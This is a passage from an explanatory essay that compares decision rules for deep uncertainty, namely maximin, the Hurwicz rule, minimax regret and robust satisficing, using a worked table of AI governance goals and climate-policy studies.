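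Critics often phrase this objection as a claim that maximin assumes infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein disagrees, because the rule is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown, whereas everyone knows that plane crashes are rare. His answer works well for someone who knows nothing about the odds, but less well for an AI analyst who knows a little. The objection also doesn't depend on the probability being tiny. If short timelines with hard alignment have a probability of 0.3 and the other cells share the rest equally, licensing still has a higher expected value than incident response (4.97 versus 3.70).

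Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argues that this happens only where maximizing expected value would lead to a choice that is as good or almost as good. The version of the table with reduced gains fits that claim.

### When regulators might still use the rule

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In one, the worst case is very bad and fairly probable. In another, it is improbable but bad enough to dominate the expected value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may lead to the same choice in both. In a third, the probabilities have "fat tails", so very bad outcomes are likelier than merely bad ones. In the fourth, which matters most here, regulators can't assign probabilities at all.

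For that situation, Sunstein's 2024 article proposes a rough comparison of costs and benefits that needs no probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by guarding against it. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a new technology could bring anything from a net loss of $10 million to a net benefit of $2 billion a year. Maximin favours the ban, but a regulator who can bear a loss of $10 million might sensibly allow the technology. If the worst case involved deaths, the case for the ban would be much stronger.

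This test gives maximin little support in the worked table. Choosing incident response over verification raises the worst score by one point but lowers the best score by four. Choosing it over the state-led project raises the worst score by three points but lowers the best by five. The one-point gain would justify choosing incident response over verification only if it marked a very important difference, such as that between a disaster and extinction.

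Sunstein also warns that a society that spends heavily to remove one catastrophic hazard of unknown probability may have nothing left for a very serious hazard with a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability, including one from AI, are reasonable when waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

### When the worst cell is nearly hopeless

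Maximin has a problem when no goal on the list helps much in the worst cell, because it then ranks the goals by small differences in the future where policy can achieve least.

Harsanyi makes a similar point against Rawls with a medical case. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover fully, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Rawls's principle favours the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the drug would do the other far more good. A follower of Rawls might answer that fairness gives the worse-off person a special claim. That answer does not apply to scenarios, because only one will happen and none can be treated unfairly.

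A hopeless state can lead maximin to recommend doing nothing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Hansson's example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake but would harm animals that drink from it. Experts disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment and whether it would work. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5.

| Option | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
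|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst result, which occurs if the lake is beyond saving, is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so the maximin choice is not to treat the lake. Hansson accepts this as the precautionary choice, since treatment could make the worst case worse. In AI governance, the same reasoning would count against any costly goal that achieves nothing under short timelines and hard alignment, however much it achieved in other scenarios.

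If one scenario is so hopeless that every goal scores 0 in it, plain maximin ranks them all equally. *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) examines *lexicographic maximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst scores, then the third-worst, and so on. Verification then wins with a second-worst score of 5, against 4 for incident response, 3 for licensing and 1 for the state-led project. An advantage of this rule is that a scenario where all goals tie can't affect the choice. But the tie has to be exact. If incident response scores 0.1 in the hopeless scenario and the others score 0, incident response wins again.

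### The Hurwicz rule

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule, which also takes account of each goal's best score. The analyst chooses a weight a between 0 and 1 and calculates:

Hurwicz score = a × best score + (1 − a) × worst score

The rule is maximin when a = 0 and depends only on the best case when a = 1. For the worked table, the formula gives 1 + 8a for licensing, 2 + 6a for verification, 3 + a for incident response and 9a for the state-led project.

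| Goal | a = 0 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.3 | a = 0.7 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| Verification | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Incident response | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| State-led project | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

Incident response ranks first when a is below 0.2, verification when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and licensing when it is above 0.5. At a = 1, the state-led project ties with licensing. Like expected value, the rule requires scores on an interval scale.

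The rule still ignores everything between the best and worst cells. A goal scoring 9, 1, 1 and 1 would do as well as licensing, which scores 9, 8, 3 and 1. A blog post, *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, explains that this follows from assumptions that look harmless. Suppose that reordering the cells or splitting one in two makes no difference. A goal scoring 0, 0 and 10 then reduces to 0 and 10, and a goal scoring 10, 10 and 0 reduces to 10 and 0. These differ only in order, so the goals are equally good. Reordering the second gives 0, 10 and 10. A goal scoring 0, 6 and 10 is at least as good as the first and at most as good as the second, so it must equal both, and the 6 has no effect. John Milnor's theorem, discussed later with the modelling studies, uses similar axioms.

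Another compromise does take the middle cells into account. Hodges and Lehmann proposed it in 1952, as quoted by Sniedovich. It rules out any goal whose worst score is more than a set limit below the maximin goal's worst score, then picks the remaining goal with the highest expected value, using best-guess probabilities. If the limit is one point and the cells are equally likely, only incident response and verification remain, and verification has the higher expected value. If the limit is two points, licensing also remains and has the highest expected value.

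Someone also has to choose the weight in the Hurwicz rule. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends a related method for catastrophic risks, including runaway AI, and describes its weight as a balance between hope and fear. Farber's weight applies to the worst case, so a weight of 0.8 corresponds to a = 0.2 here. The best and worst cases in Farber's method can themselves be expected values under rival probability estimates.

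The value a can't be read as the probability of the cell where things go best, because that cell differs by goal. It is long timelines with easy alignment for licensing, long timelines with hard alignment for verification, and short timelines with easy alignment for the state-led project. With a = 0.5, the rule gives each goal's best cell a weight of one half and gives the other half to the same worst cell each time. As probabilities, the weights on these four cells would add up to 2.

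The weight makes more sense as an expression of how cautious someone is. Someone who would accept a guaranteed score of 3 in place of a goal that might score anywhere from 0 to 10 has a weight of 0.3. But that doesn't establish how cautious a government should be on behalf of everyone its policy affects. Two reasonable officials could easily choose 0.1 and 0.3, and then rank different goals first. Farber sees this openness as an advantage, because elected or appointed officials have to make the value judgement themselves instead of leaving it inside a technical analysis. But if they choose the weight after seeing the table, they can pick whichever value favours the goal they already preferred.

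## Minimax regret: limiting the loss from having chosen wrongly

Maximin and the Hurwicz rule use only a goal's own best and worst scores, without comparing them with what another goal would have scored in the same cell. In 1951 Leonard Savage, whose later axioms support expected value, based minimax regret on that comparison. He thought maximin "ultrapessimistic". *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) reports one complaint that maximin can require people to act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they collect.

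### Building the regret table

The best scores in the columns of the worked table are 9 (licensing), 8 (licensing and verification), 9 (the state-led project) and 3 (incident response). A goal's regret in each column is the best score there minus the goal's own score. The goal whose largest regret is smallest wins.

| Goal | Long, easy | Long, hard | Short, easy | Short, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
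| Licensing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Verification | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Incident response | 5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| State-led project | 4 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Verification ranks first. It isn't the sole best goal in any cell, but it is never more than 4 points behind the best one. "Regret" here means the difference between a goal's score and the best score in the same cell.

Minimax regret differs from expected value because it uses the largest regret instead of the average. Weighting each goal's regrets by the probabilities of the cells and adding them up gives the same ranking as expected value, since every goal is measured against the same best scores. With equal weights, the average regret is 2 for licensing and 2.25 for verification, so licensing comes first again.

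### Why a hopeless cell matters less

The cell for short timelines with hard alignment decided the whole ranking under maximin, but it has little influence under minimax regret. None of the four goals has its largest regret in that cell. The best score there is 3, so no goal can have a regret above 3, while regrets in the other cells go up to 7.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give this as a main attraction of the rule. They ran a small simulation with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random costs between 0 and 1. Minimax regret led to a slightly lower average cost (0.329) than choosing the option with the lowest worst-case cost (0.343).

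Calculating regret also cancels anything that affects all goals equally within a cell. If the scorers decide they were too gloomy about short timelines with hard alignment and add 5 points to every score in that column, the maximin choice switches from incident response to verification, but no regret changes. A panel using minimax regret therefore doesn't have to agree on how bad a scenario is overall, only on how much the goals differ in it. Anderson and Zachary give an example from British electricity planning. The cost of building a hydrogen network for home heating varies between scenarios and is hard to estimate, but it doesn't depend on how many power stations the planner orders, so it doesn't affect the regrets.

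Maximin can sometimes set a hopeless cell aside too. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that the axioms that otherwise lead to maximin allow ignoring states whose payoffs are always lower than those in all other states. The last column of the worked table doesn't meet this condition, because its scores run from 0 to 3 and the state-led project scores only 1 under long timelines with hard alignment.

### An extra option can change the winner

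The last cell has little influence only as long as no goal on the list helps much there. Suppose someone adds a fifth goal, an emergency power to shut down large data centres, which scores 0, 0, 0 and 8. It helps only under short timelines with hard alignment, and its average of 2 would put it last under equal weighting.

| Goal | Largest regret before | Largest regret after |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 6 | 7 |
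| Verification | 4 | 6 |
| Incident response | 5 | 5 |
| State-led project | 7 | 8 |
| Shutdown power | – | 9 |

The new goal, the shutdown power, raises the best score in the last cell from 3 to 8, so the other four goals' regrets there rise by 5. Verification now has a regret of 6 in that cell. Incident response has a regret of 5, no more than it already had elsewhere, and now ranks first. Adding the shutdown power, which ranks last, has reversed the order of verification and incident response even though their own scores haven't changed. Any score above 7 for the shutdown power in the last cell would have had the same effect.

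Taking a goal off the list can have the same effect. If a legislature rules out the state-led project, which had the largest regret of the original four, the best score under short timelines with easy alignment falls from 9 to 5. The largest regret for licensing then drops from 6 to 2, and licensing wins. Licensing beats each of the other three goals in two-way comparisons but comes third when all four are on the list. Anderson and Zachary show that in some tables these two-way comparisons form a cycle, with each option beating the next and the last beating the first.

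The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. Suppose the rule selects the third of four strategies, but selects the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. Chernoff felt that an undesirable fourth strategy should not influence the choice among the other three. This condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Expected value and maximin satisfy it, because both calculate a goal's result from that goal's own scores.

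The rule is hard to repair without reintroducing probabilities. Anderson and Zachary consider rules that combine a goal's regrets into one score, which varies continuously with the regrets and never improves when a regret increases. They prove that with three or more options, any such rule that satisfies Chernoff's condition is equivalent to expected value for some set of probabilities.

### Replies to Chernoff

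One reply draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1993 that nobody can judge a decision rule by axioms like this one without considering the context of the decision.

In *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge*, the economist Charles Manski (2008) proposes a principle called "respect for actuality", which holds that advice should help people do well in the choice they actually face. A farmer deciding between corn, soy and leaving the land fallow wants a good profit from one of those three options. It doesn't matter what the farmer would have done with a different list of crops. Manski observes that Chernoff appealed only to a feeling about what is reasonable, and never argued that minimax regret leaves anyone worse off.

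In Manski's view, everyone should agree to avoid dominated options when the probabilities are unknown. Minimax regret meets this requirement. If it selects a single option, that option is undominated, and if several options tie, at least one of them is normally undominated. Manski therefore claims only that minimax regret, like expected value, is a reasonable way to choose among the undominated options.

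Someone could also defend the change of winner. The shutdown power provides relevant information, because it shows that people can achieve a good deal in a cell that had looked nearly hopeless. Choosing verification now means giving up 6 points there instead of 1. But if the shutdown power is a real option, the natural response is to adopt it alongside something else. Suppose a panel scores the combination of verification and the shutdown power at 5, 8, 5 and 8, the better of the two scores in each cell. Its largest regret is then 4, the lowest on the list, so incident response won only because the combination had not been included.

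### A list that anyone can lengthen

Manski's reply works best when circumstances determine the list of options, as they do for the farmer. But analysts write the list of AI governance goals, and officials, companies and campaigners can suggest additions. They may also disagree about which goals are available. Someone who wanted incident response to win could get that result by proposing the shutdown power as another option, without disputing any scores.

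Anderson and Zachary warn of such manipulation when firms submit competing projects to a public planner. They prove that if an option is the sole best in at least one scenario, someone can make it the minimax-regret choice by adding a suitable rival. Their proof puts no limit on how good or bad the rival can be, so a fixed scale gives some protection. In the worked table, a new goal that helped only under long timelines with easy alignment would have to score above 11 in that scenario to bring licensing to the top, but the scale stops at 10.

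Many new goals leave the other goals' regrets unchanged, because a new goal can affect them only if it raises the best score in at least one cell. The voluntary code of conduct from earlier, with scores of 6, 5, 3 and 1, never does, so adding it has no effect. Minimax regret therefore satisfies a weaker version of Chernoff's condition, which *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives". As a quick test of a proposed goal, analysts can check whether it sets a new best score in any cell and, if so, examine that score closely.

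Analysts should also ask whether each goal is achievable. The scores assume that each goal is achieved, so a shutdown power that no legislature would pass still increases the regret of every other goal in any scenario where the shutdown power scores best. It would be odd to reject verification because it scored lower than a goal that was never possible.

As another remedy, Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring each option against the median option in a scenario instead of the best one, because a single extreme entry hardly moves the median. In the worked table, verification wins under this version with the original four goals. It also wins if the shutdown power is added or if the state-led project is dropped instead. But the median counts every row, so a lobby could shift it by adding several weak goals, including dominated ones that ordinary regret ignores.

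Whichever version they use, analysts can fix the list of options before anyone sees the scores, then repeat the calculation, leaving out one option at a time. Under ordinary minimax regret, verification still ranks first if either licensing or incident response is left out, but licensing ranks first if the state-led project is left out. A reader who considers that project politically impossible should therefore rank licensing first.

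### When a score of 3 marks survival

Like averages, regrets depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Suppose a score of 3 or more means humanity survives and a lower score means it doesn't. The scorers might then add 9 points to every score of 3 or more.

| Goal | Long, easy | Long, hard | Short, easy | Short, hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 18 | 17 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
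| Verification | 14 | 17 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| Incident response | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 5 |
| State-led project | 14 | 1 | 18 | 0 | 16 |

The goals rank the same within each cell as before, but incident response now wins easily. It is the only goal with which humanity survives short timelines and hard alignment, so every other goal has a regret of at least 10 in that scenario. Any bonus above 4 points, not just the 9 used here, moves incident response into first place.

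On this scale, maximin and equal weighting also choose incident response. Much of the apparent disagreement between the decision rules depended on how much worse a 2 is than a 3. An analyst who prefers minimax regret because hopeless cells have little effect on its choice should first check that the cell is hopeless for every goal, and that the small score differences there also mean small differences for people.

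### Regret across rival climate models

Climate economists face a similar problem to AI analysts. They have several credible models of how emissions affect temperature and how temperature affects the economy, but they don't agree on how likely each model is to be right. Many researchers take a weighted average of the models' results. Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, object that there is no good way to choose the weights, and propose minimax regret instead.

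The calculation used six prominent climate models and six policies. Each policy was the path of emission cuts over time that would be ideal if one of the models were true. A policy's regret under another model is how much more it costs, counting both emission cuts and climate damage, than the ideal path under that model. In a scenario grid, the models are the columns and the policies are the rows.

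DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, added a second source of uncertainty, the *discount rate*. This is the yearly percentage by which economists reduce future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. A low rate favours fast emission cuts. Economists disagree about the right rate partly because they can't predict economic growth and partly because they hold different views on what people owe to future generations. The researchers combined seven rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, with six climate models. They compared 43 policies, one tailored to each of the 42 combinations plus a policy of doing nothing.

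They repeated the analysis for nine sets of assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming. In all nine, minimax regret selected a policy designed for a discount rate of 2 per cent. In seven of the nine, that policy kept peak warming below 2°C even under the climate model most sensitive to emissions.

The rule may favour a low rate because the largest regret from doing too little is far greater if the low rate is right. Their other figures put the cost of doing nothing at 0.79 per cent of the total value of future world output when the discount rate is 5 per cent, and the cost of the ideal policy at 0.51 per cent, a difference of 0.28 percentage points. At a rate of 1 per cent, doing nothing costs 42.02 per cent and the ideal policy 3.51 per cent, a difference of more than 38 points. This comparison assumes that a point of regret means the same at both rates,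 and the survival example called that kind of assumption into question.

DeCanio and colleagues also see the rule as a way to reach agreement. If people disagree about which combination is correct, the minimax-regret policy limits how far any of them would expect the outcome to fall short of the best available. Verification in the worked table could be defended in a similar way, because people who are certain of different cells would each think it at most 4 points worse than their own favourite.

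In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) still defends the rule for climate policy because it needs no subjective probabilities and avoids the "extreme conservatism" of maximin. Manski also lists weaknesses in the earlier models. For example, they treat the path of emissions without new policy as known, and they measure welfare by world output, which ignores how income is distributed.

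### A hundred model structures

In a larger study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (July 2026), Rennels, Errickson and colleagues built 100 model structures by combining five socioeconomic scenarios, two climate models, two assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions and five estimates of economic damage. They found the best policy for each structure and tested all 100 policies in every structure. Within each structure, they averaged over uncertain quantities that had known probability distributions. They used regret only for the choice between structures, where they had no probabilities.

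The minimax-regret policy reaches zero net emissions in 2050. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies get there later, and 30 per cent only after 2100. Across the 100 structures, peak warming under the chosen policy averages 2.2°C and never exceeds 2.6°C, while some combinations of policy and structure reach 5°C. The date is early mainly because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes, on average, four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high.

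Rennels and colleagues contrast this policy with one that maximizes average welfare, weighting every structure equally, and reaches zero nearly thirty years later. Much of that gap seems to come from which policies were compared rather than from the regret rule. The researchers designed the equal-weight policy separately, so it was not among the 100 candidates. When they ranked the candidates by average regret instead of largest regret, the winner also reached zero in 2050. Ranking a fixed list by average regret gives the same order as ranking it by average welfare, so a 2050 policy also wins under equal weighting when the choice is limited to those candidates.

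The highest regrets come mostly from structures in which warming permanently slows economic growth. In the highest-regret cases, this effect comes from only one of the five damage estimates, which is used in 20 of the 100 structures and which economists still dispute. The study also assumes that governments choose a path once and never revise it as they learn more.

A few scenarios can determine the result of minimax regret, as happened in British electricity planning. In 2015 the system operator applied the rule to 19 scenarios to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone determined the recommendation of 47.8 gigawatts, and that the other 17 could vary within those extremes without affecting it. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts raised concerns about how extreme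 the two deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that the rule largely replaces the problem of choosing probabilities with that of choosing which extreme scenarios to include.

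## Satisficing thresholds: counting the cells where a goal is good enough

A satisficing rule ranks goals by the number of cells in which they reach a threshold. Each cell adds at most one point to a goal's count, however far the goal exceeds the threshold there. This limits how much any one cell can affect the ranking, which minimax regret does not do.

### Simon's rule and the robust version

The idea of "good enough" comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out the calculations that maximin or expected value require. He described a simpler procedure, now called *satisficing*. For example, a person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, so the seller takes the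 first offer of at least $15,000.

Simon's procedure considers options one at a time and stops at the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Suppose an analyst applies it to the worked table with a threshold of 3, starting from the top row. Licensing fails because it scores 1 in one cell, and verification fails because it scores 2. Incident response passes in all four cells, so the search ends before the analyst looks at the state-led project. With a threshold of 2, the search would end at verification and never reach incident response, which would also pass.

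With a threshold of 5, no goal passes in every scenario. Simon describes how people in this position can lower the threshold or look for more options. He once gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. The participants were very reluctant to choose from the list and tried to invent safer options.

*Robust satisficing* compares all the options at once and doesn't require any of them to be good enough in every scenario. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose it as a standard of rational choice for cases where nobody can give meaningful probabilities. The decision-maker first decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the option that produces it in the widest set of circumstances. Simon's procedure saves the effort of examining every option, but Mogensen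 and Thorstad point out that this can't justify robust satisficing, which starts by considering all the options and so needs a separate justification.

### Three thresholds, three winners

The table below shows in how many of the four cells each goal reaches various thresholds.

| Threshold | Licensing | Verification | Incident response | State-led project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
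| 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 6, 7 or 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Incident response wins at a threshold of 3, verification at 5 and licensing at 8. The state-led project never wins outright, but ties with licensing at 9. Raising the threshold shifts the advantage from goals that are modestly useful everywhere to goals that are excellent somewhere. A goal's position can change abruptly, as when incident response ties for first place at 4 but has a count of zero at 5, because its best score is 4.

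### Robust Decision Making

Robust satisficing is closely linked to Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND around 2000. Analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions and look for policies that do reasonably well across a wide range of them. In an early example, *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for low-emission technology.

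They first built a model in which producers choose between energy technologies. Producers learn about a new technology from others who have used it, and its cost may fall as more of them adopt it. The policies compared were a tax, a subsidy and a combination of the two, and each adjusted to events. For example, the subsidy ended if low-emission technologies captured half the market, or if they still had less than a fifth of it after 15 years.

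A search program then looked for combinations of the model's inputs that fitted the existing mix of energy technologies, current emissions and how fast technologies had spread in the past. It found 1,611 plausible combinations, each representing a possible future. Projected annual carbon emissions varied more than tenfold across these futures.

Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in world output from 1995 to 2045. They varied the five inputs that seemed most important and held the rest at their average values. The tax alone did best when producers had similar preferences, learned little from one another and gained little from falling costs. When these effects were larger, the combined policy did better. Subsidies alone were never a viable response.

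They then calculated how likely someone would have to think these effects were before preferring the combined policy. The threshold was odds of about 1 to 2, or a probability of about one in three.

Finally, they looked for counterexamples among roughly 5,000 further combinations of inputs. The tax alone also did better in some of these, such as those where producers learned nothing from one another or where energy costs had no effect on economic growth. The researchers warn that their model is crude and supports only general recommendations.

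The study calls a policy robust if its expected regret is low across most of the possible probabilities, but doesn't specify how low. Mogensen and Thorstad find the same gap in later work on RDM, where the aim is to find strategies with "small regret" and decision-makers apparently choose the cutoff. Lempert and colleagues often describe RDM as a way to identify the main trade-offs, leaving the choice of policy to decision-makers, but anyone who uses it to call a policy robust still needs a threshold.

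### Fixing the threshold before seeing the scores

Anyone who has seen the worked table can make incident response, verification or licensing win by choosing a suitable threshold. For example, a panel that lowers its threshold from 5 to 3 because no goal passed everywhere switches the winner from verification to incident response. Simon's house seller doesn't have this problem, because a seller who starts with a high price and lowers it when offers disappoint is only learning about the market.

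One safeguard is to define "good enough" in words before anyone assigns scores. A panel might say that an outcome is acceptable if no AI accident kills more than a thousand people and governments can still shut down any AI system. A separate group then judges, with a simple yes or no, whether each goal would meet that description in each cell.

Another approach is to set the threshold at the outcome expected without the goal. Simon notes that an economist would set the house seller's threshold at the price where selling and keeping the house are equally attractive. In governance, the equivalent is the outcome existing laws would produce, which may differ from cell to cell. This gives the threshold a basis outside the table, but a goal could improve on existing laws in every cell and still leave a catastrophe in one of them.

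Avoiding catastrophe can provide a natural threshold. Mogensen and Thorstad give the example of a runaway greenhouse effect that makes the Earth uninhabitable. People would call this a catastrophe even if they discovered that it had become unavoidable, because the term depends on how bad the outcome is, whatever the alternatives were. If a score of 3 marks human survival, as in the earlier example, 3 is the obvious threshold. Laws can also provide natural thresholds, such as a required level of reliability for a city's water supply.

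Many AI governance goals have no clear point at which they become good enough. The benefits of reporting AI accidents, for example, probably increase gradually as more companies take part. A threshold of 5 would then count a score of 4.9 as a failure and 5.1 as a success, although the two outcomes are nearly the same.

Setting a threshold is also harder for a group than for one person. Thorstad observes in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that the members of a group may disagree about how much of each good would be satisfactory, and even about which goods to consider. If they can't agree, they can report the winner at every threshold, as the table above does. Averaging across thresholds doesn't help, because it gives the same result as equal weighting. Each goal's counts for thresholds 1 to 10 add up to the total of its original scores, which is 21 for licensing,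 20 for verification and 15 for each of the others.

### Counting cells treats them as equally likely

Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether robust satisficing avoids probabilities. In 1972 the operations researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta studied plans in which an early decision leaves some later options open and closes others. They measured the early decision's robustness by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it kept within reach. They noted that this amounts to equal weighting if every acceptable outcome has a value of 1 and every other outcome 0.

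Counting cells also treats them as equally likely. At a threshold of 5, the scores for verification become 1, 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.75. Licensing and the state-led project average 0.5, and incident response averages 0. Ranking the goals by these averages gives the same order as ranking them by their counts. Dividing a cell in two can therefore change the result, as it can under equal weighting.

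An analyst who has probabilities for the cells can add up the probabilities of those where a goal is good enough, instead of counting them, to get the goal's chance of being good enough. With the probabilities from the expected-value example (0.18, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.28), licensing has a 0.30 chance of scoring at least 8, and the state-led project has a 0.42 chance. Licensing wins at that threshold only if the analyst counts the cells equally.

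Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible defence of a version of the rule that counts probability estimates instead of cells. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of easy alignment at 0.4, independent of timelines, but can't choose among nine estimates for the chance of short timelines. The table shows the expected values of the two leading goals.

| Chance of short timelines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
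|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 7.74 | 7.08 | 6.42 | 5.76 | 5.10 | 4.44 | 3.78 | 3.12 | 2.46 |
| Verification | 6.44 | 6.08 | 5.72 | 5.36 | 5.00 | 4.64 | 4.28 | 3.92 | 3.56 |

If an expected value of 4 is good enough, verification passes under seven estimates and licensing under six. The other two goals never reach 4.

This version also seems to rely on unstated probabilities. Savage objected that someone who assigns probabilities to probability estimates ends up with a single probability. If each of the nine estimates has an equal chance of being correct, the overall chance of short timelines is their average, 0.5. The analyst could then compare expected values at 0.5, where licensing beats verification by 5.10 to 5.00.

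The defence is that the whole set of estimates may be the right response to the evidence, with no single estimate being correct. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, hold that when evidence is incomplete, even a perfectly rational person would have no exact probability in mind. On this view, the share of estimates under which a goal passes is a measure of how much of the range of reasonable opinion supports the goal, not a probability.

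Someone who counts cells can't use that defence, because exactly one cell will turn out to be the real future. Giving each cell the same weight therefore looks just like giving it the same probability. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this version of the objection harder to escape. Even for estimates, they are unsure how many people will find the defence persuasive, because writers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists.

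The analyst also has to decide which estimates to include. The nine above are evenly spaced, but someone who wants more detail at high probabilities might add 0.65 and 0.75. Licensing is the better goal under five of the original nine estimates, but only five of the resulting eleven.

### Why not count the cells where a goal is best?

An analyst could also count the cases in which a goal is the best available, rather than those in which it is good enough. Martin Starr's *domain criterion*, from the 1960s, considers every possible assignment of probabilities to the cells, weights those assignments equally, and chooses the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of them. Starr thought that giving every cell the same probability relied too heavily on one particular set of probabilities. Lempert has named the domain criterion as an inspiration for RDM, although the criterion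 selects the best option rather than a satisfactory one.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend thresholds by comparing probability estimates to voters. The domain criterion counts the estimates under which an option is best, as in a plurality election. Robust satisficing counts the estimates under which an option is acceptable, as in approval voting, which Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn analysed in 1983.

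Plurality elections are vulnerable to *vote-splitting*. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with a subsidy, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If the ballot lists two combined policies, one with a more generous subsidy, their supporters may split evenly. Each then gets 30 per cent and the tax alone wins, although most voters still prefer either combined policy to it. Under approval voting, people who like one combined policy will usually approve of the other too, so adding the second does not hurt the first.

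Licensing has the highest expected value under five of the nine estimates and verification under four, so licensing wins if the analyst counts how many estimates favour each goal. For a similar test, suppose the analyst now lists two forms of licensing. A new agency would run the first, which keeps the original scores of 9, 8, 3 and 1. An existing ministry would run the second, which scores 8.9, 7.9, 3.2 and 1.2 because the ministry could start sooner but would develop less expertise.

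| Goal | Estimates where it is best | Estimates where it reaches 4 | Estimates where it reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing by a new agency | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Licensing by a ministry | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Verification | 4 | 7 | 2 |

Verification now wins the count of favourites by four to three, although both forms of licensing still beat it under five of the nine estimates. If we instead count the estimates under which each goal meets a threshold, adding the second form of licensing does not change the other goals' counts. Verification still wins at a threshold of 4 and licensing at 6.

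Vote-splitting matters for policy tables because analysts can divide almost any goal into variants. Mogensen and Thorstad think the danger is, if anything, greater here than in politics, because voters and candidates in a real election can respond to it, for example when a candidate withdraws, while probability estimates and policies can't.

The protection depends on a fixed threshold, which ensures that a new goal can't change any other goal's count. RDM studies often count a policy as satisfactory if its regret is small, so the result depends on the other options. Suppose a goal passes in a cell if it comes within 5 points of the best score there. In the worked table, verification and incident response both pass in all four cells. Adding the emergency shutdown power from the regret example leaves verification 6 points behind in one cell, so incident response wins alone. Lempert and colleagues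 prefer regret because decision-makers want strategies that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding such reversals.

The voting argument shows that approval voting has an advantage over plurality voting, but other systems may be better than both. An analyst could instead compare the goals in pairs, preferring whichever has the higher expected value under more estimates. Licensing by a ministry beats every other goal in this test, including licensing by a new agency (six estimates to three). Pairwise comparison avoids the split vote here without a threshold, although in other tables it can produce a cycle with no winner. Mogensen and Thorstad regard such alternatives as the strongest obstacle to justifying robust satisficing.

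### Dominated goals and near misses

Scores on the same side of a threshold count the same, so a dominated goal can tie for first place. Suppose a cheaper form of verification scores 5, 5, 5 and 0. The original scores 5, 8, 5 and 2, so it dominates the cheaper form. At a threshold of 5, both pass in three cells and share first place.

The philosopher Michael Slote defended a form of satisficing that accepts such choices. In his view, a person selling a house may reasonably take a good price even if a higher one is available at no extra effort. That is hard to accept for public policy, where other people bear the consequences of choosing the worse option. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using the threshold only as a first step. The analyst finds the goals with the highest count, then chooses between them on other grounds, such as by dropping dominated ones. This solves the problem because whenever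 a dominated goal reaches the threshold, the goal that dominates it does too, so a dominated goal can at most tie for the highest count.

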